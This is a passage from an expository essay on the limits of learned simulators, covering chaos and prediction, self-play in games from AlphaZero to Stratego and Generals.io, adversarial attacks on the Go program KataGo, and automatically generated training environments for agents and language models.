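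This was a hindcast, a test on a past period, so the optimizer could use the weather that actually followed. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that good starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time for a forecast. Even that proof is doubtful, because small changes at the start can greatly alter what a chaotic model predicts later, and the optimizer may have found errors that cancel GraphCast's own. When they ran Pangu-Weather from the same starting conditions, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This suggests that the starting conditions were better, but that much of GraphCast's gain came from offsetting its own faults. Adding only the average adjustment, which requires no knowledge of the particular weather to come, reduced GraphCast's error by 1% to 2%.

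The missing butterfly effect seems to do no harm in day-to-day forecasting, because errors in the starting conditions are currently large and the learned models reproduce the growth of large errors realistically. It matters more when someone uses a learned simulator to decide how far ahead to plan. A world model can pass every test of accuracy over ten days and still lead its users to the wrong conclusion about whether day thirty can be forecast. If a learned model of an economy had the same defect, an agent practising inside it could come to trust detailed plans that extend far past the point where prediction is possible.

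### Battles, posts and families

Chaos can also appear in much cruder simulators. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos, and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) describes a very simple combat model studied at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advises the military. Each side's losses depend on the other's strength, and a side calls for reinforcements when the battle is going badly enough. Nothing in the model is random, but the winner could change back and forth as the starting forces were varied slightly, and giving one side more troops could turn its win into a loss.

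They traced this behaviour to decisions that depend on the state of the battle. A side that starts with a few extra troops may call for reinforcements later, and they may then arrive too late. A rule of this kind can make outcomes harder to forecast than in pinball. Near the threshold, the smallest difference in strength decides whether reinforcements set out today or tomorrow, so the error jumps instead of growing smoothly. A planner who compares two army sizes by running the model once for each may mistake noise for a real effect. Averaging over many runs with slightly different starting forces would be safer. The study examined how a model behaves, not how well combat models forecast real battles.

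Researchers generally study the predictability of social systems by measuring how much of the variation in an outcome they can predict, rather than by calculating a Lyapunov exponent. They then debate why the rest is unpredicted. The forecaster may lack data or a good model, or the outcome may depend on events that no data available beforehand could reveal. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) try to separate these causes in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*. They predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using extensive data on the users, the content and the users' past success. Their best model explained less than half of the variation.

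They could not tell from that score alone whether better data would help, so they also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network they knew everything about. Near-complete knowledge allowed much better predictions, but only if all posts were equally appealing. A slight variation in appeal, or a small error in estimating it, limited accuracy to roughly what they had achieved on Twitter. They conclude that much of the remaining variation is probably impossible to predict, which is plausible if real posts spread as the simulation assumes.

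The Fragile Families Challenge similarly tested how well people's lives can be predicted. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

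These scores are very low, but they do not establish the limit of prediction. The survey had three times as many variables as families, which makes weak patterns very hard to find. It also left out facts that somebody could have known. If a mother lost her job when her child was 14, her employer's accounts might have given some warning years earlier, but the survey did not include them. If the employer closed after a fire, no survey taken when the child was nine could have helped. More families and better questions would reduce the errors caused by too little data, but not those caused by events like the fire. Simulating families would not solve the problem either, because a simulator can produce millions of them but only with the causes that its makers already know about or that its training data contain.

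### Whether chaos limits a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, extend the pinball argument to machines far more intelligent than people. They define a superintelligence as having unlimited thinking power while still obeying the laws of physics. In a chaotic system, more thinking cannot recover information that nobody measured, and how far ahead one can predict grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement. A superintelligence will therefore do some tasks little better than people do. Heninger and Johnson suspect that these include predicting parts of human behaviour, which would make it harder for a machine to gain precise, lasting control over a person.

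The argument shows that machines cannot be omniscient, but they could be very capable without omniscience. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead, yet they build houses, sail ships and grow food. An argument that chaos makes long-range planning impossible would rule out human achievements too. Chaos would keep machines near the human level only if people had already found most of the useful regularities in the world, and chaos theory does not imply that they have. Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that many tasks can be done much better than people do them.

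One way to succeed in a chaotic world without predicting it in detail is to stay out of the chaotic parts. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it, so it seldom goes near the disks. To do this, a planner must know where the chaos is and have enough control to avoid it. An opponent may have good reason to force the planner back into the chaotic parts. Pinball designers seem to do this to players by making certain ramps release extra balls.

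Another reply is to predict averages. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but its normal range is easy to state, and climate projections rely on a similar distinction. Insurers likewise use average rates of house fires without needing to know whose house will burn down. Averages stay predictable only if the underlying pattern is stable, and Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems drift unpredictably between quite different patterns. Averages also don't help someone whose plan depends on a single election.

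A planner can also correct course often, in which case the horizon formula limits the time between observations rather than the length of the whole project. If a camera locates the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a player can nudge the ball in flight, the player has about three bounces before the error approaches the size of a disk. By observing and nudging the ball every two bounces, the player could keep it among the disks indefinitely. This works only if the planner can act on the observations. Forecasters observe the weather many times a day but have almost no way of changing it.

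Chaos can be useful for control, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to use this in *Controlling Chaos*. A chaotic system passes close to many repeating cycles but never settles into one, because they are all unstable. Their method is to choose a useful cycle, wait until the system comes near it, and then make a tiny change to an adjustable setting, such as the strength of a magnetic field, calculated to bring the next pass closer to the cycle. Repeating this on every pass keeps the system in a regular motion with very little force.

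The method needs a fresh measurement on nearly every pass, but it doesn't need a long forecast or even the full equations, since measurements near the chosen cycle can show how the system responds there. If the measurements stop, the remaining error grows again at the rate λ, and the system soon leaves the cycle. If the controller uses smaller pushes, it also has to wait longer for the system to come close enough to the cycle. And it has to outweigh every other disturbance, which is feasible for a laboratory instrument. In the atmosphere, countless other small pushes would grow just as fast, and in a market or a war, some of them would come from rivals who are also watching and correcting.

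All of these replies rely less on forecasting and more on reacting. To train an agent to react well, a simulator must therefore present the right range of situations, but it need not reproduce the particular future that will occur. Prediction errors must also grow as fast in the simulator as they do in reality, or the agent will learn to make new observations too rarely.

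## Experiments with self-play in games with known rules

The rules of chess describe the game completely, so a program that follows them is a perfect simulator, and the per-step error in the simulation lemma is zero. The starting position is also known exactly, which leaves sparse feedback as the main difficulty.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes a position and outputs p, a list of probabilities for the moves, and v, a forecast of the final result between −1 and 1. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training loop:

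1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows a path through the tree of possible moves, favouring moves that have a high probability in p, have led to high values so far, and have had few visits. At the end of the path the network evaluates the position, and the program averages that value into the score of every move along the way.
2. The share of visits that each move received becomes a new list of probabilities, π. The program draws its move at random from π.
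3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and uses the adjusted network in later games.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the game's result. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it moves the network's initial move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The third is a regularization term, scaled by a small constant c, that discourages large network weights θ.

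Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but 400 of the 800 simulations go through it because the positions that follow score well. The training target for that move is then 50%. After training, the network will give such sacrifices a higher probability, so the search will try them sooner and can use its 800 simulations to examine the positions that follow.

Averaging also protects the search from the optimizer's curse. Traditional chess programs assume each side always plays its best move and pass a single value up the tree, so the largest evaluation errors can be passed up too. Silver and colleagues suggest that errors tend to cancel out when AlphaZero averages its evaluations.

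In the 2017 experiments, training took 9 hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi (Japanese chess), and 34 hours and 21 million games for Go. The chess run generated almost 1,400 games a second on 5,000 specialized chips, so the same work would take one chip about five years.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) reported the final evaluation, which used a longer Go training run of 13 days. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, which complicates any comparison of their efficiency.

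### From one result to feedback on every move

The search gives the network a target at every move instead of one per game. The chess run trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in total, or 65 for each game played. Each position came with a full list of move probabilities as well as the game's final result.

The value forecast also helps assign credit to earlier moves. Near the end of a game, few moves remain that could change the result, so the network can learn to forecast the result from those positions early in training. A search from slightly earlier positions then reaches positions that the network already evaluates accurately, so it can find good moves without playing to the end. Those better moves make the result easier to forecast from even earlier positions. Silver and colleagues point out that in several games AlphaZero gave up pieces for an advantage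 that came much later.

Much of this feedback comes from computation rather than new evidence. The search works out consequences that the rules already imply, much like the discernment Byrnes attributes to mathematicians. The results of finished games correct the search. The simulator must be accurate, because errors in its rules would end up in the training targets.

Self-play also keeps the results informative. If one side wins with probability q, and draws are ignored, the average information in a result is

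H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A win-or-loss result gives an average of 1 bit of information at even odds but only about 0.08 bits when one side wins 99% of the time, so about twelve such lopsided games give as much information as one even game. A player facing a copy of itself stays at even odds however strong it becomes. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, described this effect in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), saying that whenever a player discovers something small, its opponent immediately uses it too.

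### When self-play converges

AlphaZero had four advantages that a company or an army lacks: exact rules, new games that took almost no resources to start, a score nobody could dispute, and two players with exactly opposed interests. The last advantage is the least obvious, and most of the theory of self-play depends on it.

Even when players have opposed interests, learning to beat the latest version of oneself does not guarantee progress. Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Training each new version against the last produces one that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors, and then one that always plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but none is a better player than the first.

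Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this by having each player respond to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved that in a two-player game with opposed interests, these averages converge to an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's fair value against any opponent, including one the program has never played.

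A more general result uses regret, which is how much more per game, on average, a player would have gained by using the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players' regret is at most ε, each player's average strategy earns at most 2ε less than its fair value against any opponent. Standard methods reduce regret in proportion to 1/√T after T games, so halving the possible loss takes four times as many games.

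These guarantees do not fully carry over to large neural networks, which find only approximate best responses and cannot easily average all their past strategies. With three or more players, or with shared interests, the averaged strategies may give no protection. For example, two groups of drivers who practise separately could each learn to drive safely among themselves, but crash when they meet because one group drives on the left and the other on the right.

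### Relaxing the conditions

DeepMind's MuZero (2019) searched with a learned model instead of the game's rules. The model predicts the reward, the value and the best move probabilities at each imagined step, without having to reproduce the board. This is close to the value-equivalent model described earlier, which can be wrong about details that don't affect value. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. But an exact program still ran the real games, rejected illegal moves and determined the winner. MuZero could correct its model with as many perfect observations as it needed, which is much easier than modelling a company from a few hundred histories.

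Longer games required more than self-play alone. Quanta Magazine's article listed StarCraft II, a war game in which players command armies and see only part of the map, among the games in which machines could not yet beat top humans. By the end of 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar had outranked 99.8% of the game's ranked players. It first imitated human games, then trained in a league. To address the rock-paper-scissors problem, the league included both main agents and exploiters, which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

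OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a team game that lasts about 45 minutes, without imitating people. It made roughly 20,000 decisions a game. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, after playing about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months by OpenAI's count. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) points out that OpenAI Five also relied on past versions of itself as opponents and on frequent rewards designed by hand.

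Stratego poses a different problem because players hide the identity of their pieces, so good play requires bluffing and some randomness. The game has about 10⁵³⁵ possible states, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and DeepMind (2022) found that game-tree search could not handle it. DeepMind instead dropped search and changed the learning rule in its program, DeepNash. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains that the program is penalized in each round for moving far from a reference policy, and the solution to this modified game becomes the next reference. The penalty stops the policies from going in circles.

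DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, says in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he had never before seen a program come close to beating an experienced player. Later work used simpler methods. Straka and colleagues report that Sokota and colleagues reached superhuman play with a single learner, and that a carefully tuned general-purpose method can match or beat specialized ones on smaller games.

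Cooperation was harder to learn without people. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then move simultaneously. Self-play had produced very strong agents for a two-player version, but in the full game an agent trained only with copies of itself can develop conventions that human players do not share. Meta's Cicero (2022) therefore learned from tens of thousands of human games and the messages players sent in them, and its planner penalized strategies that strayed too far from the way people play. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

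Management and politics resemble Diplomacy more than chess in this respect. A simulated negotiator could close millions of deals with copies of itself and still fail with a human buyer, even if every price and contract in the simulation were accurate. A large archive of human play let Cicero avoid this problem, but a comparable archive may not exist for unusual negotiations.

### Bare results and detailed replays

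Most of these systems used search, imitation or frequent rewards to make up for sparse results, though DeepNash used none of the three. Straka and colleagues tested how well an agent could play Generals.io, an online war game, without such help. Each player expands across a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells and tries to capture the opponent's base, but sees only its own territory and the cells next to it. The agent's only rewards were +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Its self-play games averaged about 730 turns, or six minutes at the online game's normal speed.

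After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the agent played on the public ladder for two months. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Sparse feedback was therefore enough for superhuman play over hundreds of steps, provided that games could be simulated extremely quickly. The simulator alone could run about 43 million turns, or roughly 58,000 average games, a second on one chip, though the neural network slowed training.

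The agent still needed an easier start. Two random players on a full-sized map seldom find each other's bases, so even though they are evenly matched, nearly every game is a draw and provides almost no information. Straka and colleagues first placed the bases 2 to 6 steps apart, then widened the gap in stages to 17 to 28 steps. They moved to the next stage when the agent won at least 60% of its games against an opponent making random moves.

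They also measured how much reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress, would have helped. They trained four agents with shaping and four without. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, or about 63%, and the best unshaped agent rated above two of the four shaped ones. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much experience. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further at that scale, but they did not test this. On this evidence, shaping speeds up training, but it is unclear whether it also raises the level an agent eventually reaches.

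Dense feedback should matter more when the number of games is small. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this without self-play. A language model writes a program to play a game, studies the program's matches against archived programs written by people, and revises the code. It gets 128 test matches against chosen opponents and 16 full evaluations that return a rating and a rank. In an experiment with the model GLM-5.3, one version received detailed replays of the test matches, and the other learned only whether it had won. Both received the full evaluations.

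| Game | Detailed replays | Win or not only | Detailed replays, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2,236 (1st) | 1,710 (11th) | 2,282 (1st) |
| AntWar | 1,119 (9th) | 881 (22nd) | 1,464 (5th) |
| Miracle | 1,528 (15th) | 1,461 (23rd) | 1,437 (26th) |

The figures are Elo ratings, with ranks among the human programs in brackets. The model did better with replays in all three games, but only the Pacman result is convincing. The last column gives the median of three runs from the main experiment, in which the same model also had replays. On AntWar and Miracle, these ratings differ from those in the first column by more than the apparent gain from replays, and on Miracle the rating is lower than the one without replays.

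The Pacman gap is still large, and it makes sense because a replay can show that a program keeps walking into the same trap, while a bare loss cannot. The experiment also supports using well-matched opponents, since always testing against the four highest-ranked programs gave the lowest rating in all three games. A learner with 128 business histories would likewise benefit from knowing how each company failed, not just that it did. But someone would have to record those details, and the learner would need enough prior knowledge to interpret them.

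### Positions that self-play never visits

Playing an evenly matched opponent is informative only about the situations that the two players reach. In Go, this left a serious gap in the training of KataGo, an open-source program that uses a refined version of AlphaZero's method and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

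The attack's main strategy is to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. More search helps only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, because until then it relies on the same mistaken evaluations. A strong human player learned the strategy and won with it without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other Go programs trained separately, which suggests that the weakness comes from the general approach and not from a flaw specific to one network.

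Self-play was unlikely to correct the mistake. Strong players rarely build such rings, so the training games contained few of them. If a ring did appear, both copies would misjudge it in the same way, and neither would be likely to attack it. Millions more games would mostly add evidence about positions the program already played well.

The obvious remedy is to train on the missing positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested one version of KataGo trained on hand-built examples of the attack, another trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a program with a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defended programs seem to have learned to handle particular examples but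 not the general danger.

These failures are discouraging because Go is a favourable case. The simulator is exact, games take little compute, and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect. The guarantee for equilibrium strategies covers every opponent, but KataGo had evidently not reached an equilibrium, even though it was superhuman against ordinary opponents. The Generals.io agent's ladder record likewise doesn't rule out exploitable weaknesses, because human opponents playing a few hundred games search for them much less thoroughly than a program trained to find them.

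The attackers could play a frozen copy of their victim as often as they liked, an advantage that a business rival or an enemy general would usually lack. A company could limit this danger by keeping its planning agent private and updating it after each loss, but it would lose much of that protection if a rival obtained a copy.

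## Experiments with generated environments and automatic curricula

AlphaZero mastered one game at a time, each with an exact simulator. No such simulator exists for a company or an election. An alternative is to generate many different crude simulators, in the hope that an agent able to cope with all of them will also cope with reality. The test of this approach is how far the agent's skills transfer, from new levels of a game it knows to new games built with the same software, new kinds of task, and finally real work.

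### New levels of a familiar game

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels, to measure how well agents play new levels of a game they have trained on. For each game, they trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, then tested them on other levels. Agents trained on few levels did well on those but much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Every agent trained for the same 200 million steps, so the improvement came from the variety of levels rather than extra training.

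In another experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved to the next level only after completing the current one. They became competent at the first several levels of most games. Cobbe and colleagues then shuffled the order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An agent that practised on a single simulated company, with the same customers and the same recession every time, could fail in the same way.

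Random generation wastes much of its variety, because blocks scattered at random seldom form a maze. Automatic curricula try to generate tasks that are worth practising. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this for a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course. Five settings describe each course: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations:

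1. It copies courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200 (a score of 230 counts as a solution) and randomly changes their settings. It keeps a new course only if an existing agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, and gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
2. It trains each agent a little further on its own course.
3. From time to time it tries the agents on one another's courses, and replaces a course's agent if another does better.

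To test whether the detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new agents directly on them. The best scores from five attempts at each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These agents had learned to stop in front of hard obstacles, because they lost 100 points if they fell. Training agents on gradually harder versions of a course also failed for many courses. Agents apparently needed skills from other courses that nobody would have chosen as preparation. The comparison shows that a curriculum can make hard tasks learnable, but each agent was tested on a course it had trained on.

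*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tested agents on mazes they had never seen. Its method, PAIRED, trains an adversary to build mazes by placing the walls, the start and the goal. An adversary rewarded only for the agent's failures would wall off the goal, which would teach the agent nothing. PAIRED therefore adds a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the adversary for regret. In self-play, regret compares a player's results with the best strategy in hindsight. In PAIRED, it is the antagonist's score minus the score of the protagonist, the agent PAIRED is meant to train.

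Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher for faster solutions:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets the most reward for choosing the short maze, the easiest one that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, regret on that maze falls towards zero and the long maze becomes the adversary's best choice, so the difficulty rises without anyone setting a schedule.

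Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on two difficult hand-designed mazes. PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials on one and 18% on the other. Agents trained on random mazes never reached it, and those trained against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail reached it in 10% and 0% of trials. PAIRED's success rates are low, but its training included no hand-designed mazes. The method also depends on the antagonist's ability, because a solvable maze that defeats both agents has a measured regret of zero and drops out of the curriculum.

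### New games in one engine

Opponents can also create tasks for each other. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams playing hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored otherwise. Neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The teams developed their strategies in six phases. First the seekers learned to chase, and then the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers responded by using ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders began locking the ramps away in advance. In the fifth phase, the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter, and in the sixth, the hiders locked the boxes too.

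Agents could ride a box only because the simulated physics let them propel it while standing on it. In one phase of the curriculum, agents therefore learned model exploitation, and in the next they learned a defence against it. Baker and colleagues also trained the agents on five new tests of memory and object handling in the same engine. On three of them, agents that had practised hide-and-seek had an advantage over both comparison groups, which is modest transfer after hundreds of millions of games.

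DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated the games as well as the levels. Its software combined landscapes, objects, other players and goals, such as standing near a purple cube or staying out of an opponent's sight. After playing about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, the final agents could earn some reward on nearly every new game generated for testing, and the few exceptions were impossible for people too. Earning some reward is a low standard, though, and all the games shared the same physics and kinds of goal.

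In 2023 DeepMind presented AdA, an agent trained in an enlarged XLand where objects could merge or change when they touched. AdA often could not see the rules for these changes beforehand and had to discover them. DeepMind put the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰. AdA got several trials at each new task and could remember the earlier ones, but its network weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by experimenting and using what it found. The training curriculum favoured tasks at the edge of its ability, chosen partly by estimates of regret.

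AdA improved within a few trials on 30 hand-written tasks, at about the same pace as human players. It did not master all of the tasks, and people did better on some. Still, this is the clearest case of variety producing something more useful than memorized solutions, because a habit of testing a rule before relying on it could help outside XLand. DeepMind compared AdA with people only inside XLand, where AdA had far more experience.

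An agent that never earns a reward learns nothing, however varied its tasks are. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) addressed this by adding hints to the environment's responses. The researchers trained language models on simulated science experiments and on requests that require calls to software functions. Some responses included a suggested next action, such as entering the laboratory, in the first half of training and extra information about the current state in the second half. The researchers then tested the models without hints on new tasks from the same environments. The average gain over ordinary training was 2.82 percentage points across two model sizes and three training methods.

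That effect is small and noisy. Yuan and colleagues tested each model every five training steps and recorded its best result, which inflates the scores both with and without hints. The science scores are all multiples of 1/128, so the typical gain of about 5.5 points on science is seven more successes in 128. Hints also lowered one model's success on requests that lacked essential information from 41% to 34%, perhaps because the model had learned to carry on when it should have asked a question.

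### New kinds of task

Language models can write tasks as well as solve them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one model do both, starting with programming exercises. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output. As proposer, the model might write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, along with a list to try it on. A code executor runs the program to check that it works and to compute the correct output. As solver, the model then sees part of the exercise and must work out the rest: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program.

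The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from penalties for bad formatting. If the solver succeeds in a share s of several attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer's reward is 0.875 for an exercise that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one that it gets right half the time. The formula gives the highest reward for exercises that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

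The skills carried over from code to mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter version already specialized in programming gained an average of 15.2 points on mathematics tests, while comparable models trained on expert-written coding tasks gained 0.65. Average gains across code and mathematics also grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code.

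Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied whether self-play training adds new reasoning ability or makes existing ability more reliable in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, so its average pass@1 is 6%. With 200 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 98% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@200 is 99%. If training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 30% while average pass@200 falls to 50%.

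The results followed this pattern weakly. Self-play helped when the models had few attempts, and the original models did better when they had many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues tested only models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also argue formally that self-play cannot produce a solution to which the original model gives zero probability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice training is limited because it cannot reinforce a solution that the model never generates during training.

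Even if they are right, greater reliability could matter a lot over long horizons. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. Even the 70% model can do the task by the standard of pass@k if k is large enough, but a company can't carry out a business plan 1,250 times and keep the best result.

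SPIRAL (2025) trained language models on tasks further from mathematics, having them play simple two-player games against themselves, including tic-tac-toe and a three-card poker game. In the original preprint, training a 4-billion-parameter model on the poker game alone improved its mathematics results by 8.6% and its general reasoning by 8.4%. The poker game teaches no mathematics beyond simple odds, so the model probably got better at applying what it already knew, for example by working through cases in order.

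*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined self-play by a language model with PAIRED's idea of regret. As designer, the model writes an environment as a Python program, with its own rules and scoring, plus a hint that helps without revealing the answer. As player, it attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the difference between the average scores is the estimated regret. On one generated puzzle about audio, the player averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, so the regret was 0.35. A hint makes no difference if the environment is impossible or already easy, so the player with the hint can replace PAIRED's antagonist. Regret made up 40% of the designer's reward, and the rest favoured environments that the player won about half the time.

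A 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3 after 400 rounds of practice on generated puzzle games. The same model reached 53.0 after training on an existing hand-built set of environments. The gains from the generated games were smaller on tasks less like those games. They averaged 13.2 points on four sets of logic and procedural puzzles, but were 5.4 on science questions, 4.1 on programming and about 1 on competition mathematics. In a separate experiment with simulated software tools, the model also gained most on the benchmark most like its generated environments.

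Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Limiting the games to two kinds of skill instead of six lowered the average from 58.3 to 53.7. Training on a fixed pool of environments written by the stronger model GPT-5.5 gave 53.0. This suggests that adapting environments to the learner can matter more than having a stronger model design them, although the fixed pool also lacked SPADE's record of past environments. They reported each version's best checkpoint on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are probably a little high.

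The designer also needed outside material to keep its environments varied. In the full system, it read passages sampled from 15,000 mathematics and science documents before writing each environment. Without these passages, variety fell from the equivalent of 68 distinct environments per hundred to 4, and the designer once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

### Towards real work

Corecraft comes closer to an actual job. It simulates the customer support desk of a fictional shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 linked records (orders, warranties, stock levels, support tickets) and 23 software tools. It includes realistic flaws, such as incomplete records and searches that return only the first ten results without any notice that the list was cut off. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks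 in this environment. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and another language model marked the answers against it. The reward was the share of items satisfied, which gives much more detailed feedback than a single pass or fail.

After one pass through the training tasks, the model fully satisfied the checklist on 36.76% of 150 held-out tasks in the same shop, up from 25.37%. On a benchmark with 108 varied tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, its success rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, or about seven more tasks. The share it completed in all three test runs nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%. This gain in consistency is notable, given Narayanan's view that systems learn much of their reliability in deployment.

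One carefully built company produced gains on quite different work, which seems to favour fidelity over variety. *Corecraft*, a workshop summary by Mehta (2026), attributes the transfer to the environment's design, including its realistic workflows. But Mehta and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with a model trained on a cruder version of the shop. SPADE's models also improved at using software tools, though they trained without a detailed replica of any company.

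The two projects have one test in common, a simulated retail help desk. Corecraft raised its model's score there by 7.4 points, and SPADE raised its largest model's by 3.5. We would expect this if resemblance helps, but the models and training differed too much for the comparison to be conclusive. Surge AI both built Corecraft and ran the Corecraft study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

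The servers, coursework and help desks in these experiments were simulations or benchmark exercises with automatic scoring, so performance in real workplaces requires separate evidence.

### Whether the generator sets the limit

Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, thinks that open-ended generation could lead to general intelligence. In 2019 he proposed that algorithms should produce their own network designs, learning methods and training environments, instead of leaving people to invent each part. The main reason, given in the introduction to Wang and colleagues' POET paper, is that nobody knows which intermediate skills lead from present systems to human-level ones, so nobody can write the curriculum in advance. Natural evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence, created problems and solutions together. Wang and colleagues add that practice at a fixed task such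 as Go will never teach a system to write poetry, however strong its opponents become, so the tasks have to change.

Hughes and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2024 that superhuman AI will require open-endedness. They call a system open-ended if an observer keeps finding its products both novel and learnable, meaning that the products are hard to predict from earlier ones but become easier to predict as the observer studies more of them. Random noise isn't learnable because studying it doesn't make it more predictable, and a fixed dataset eventually stops being novel to an observer who keeps studying it.

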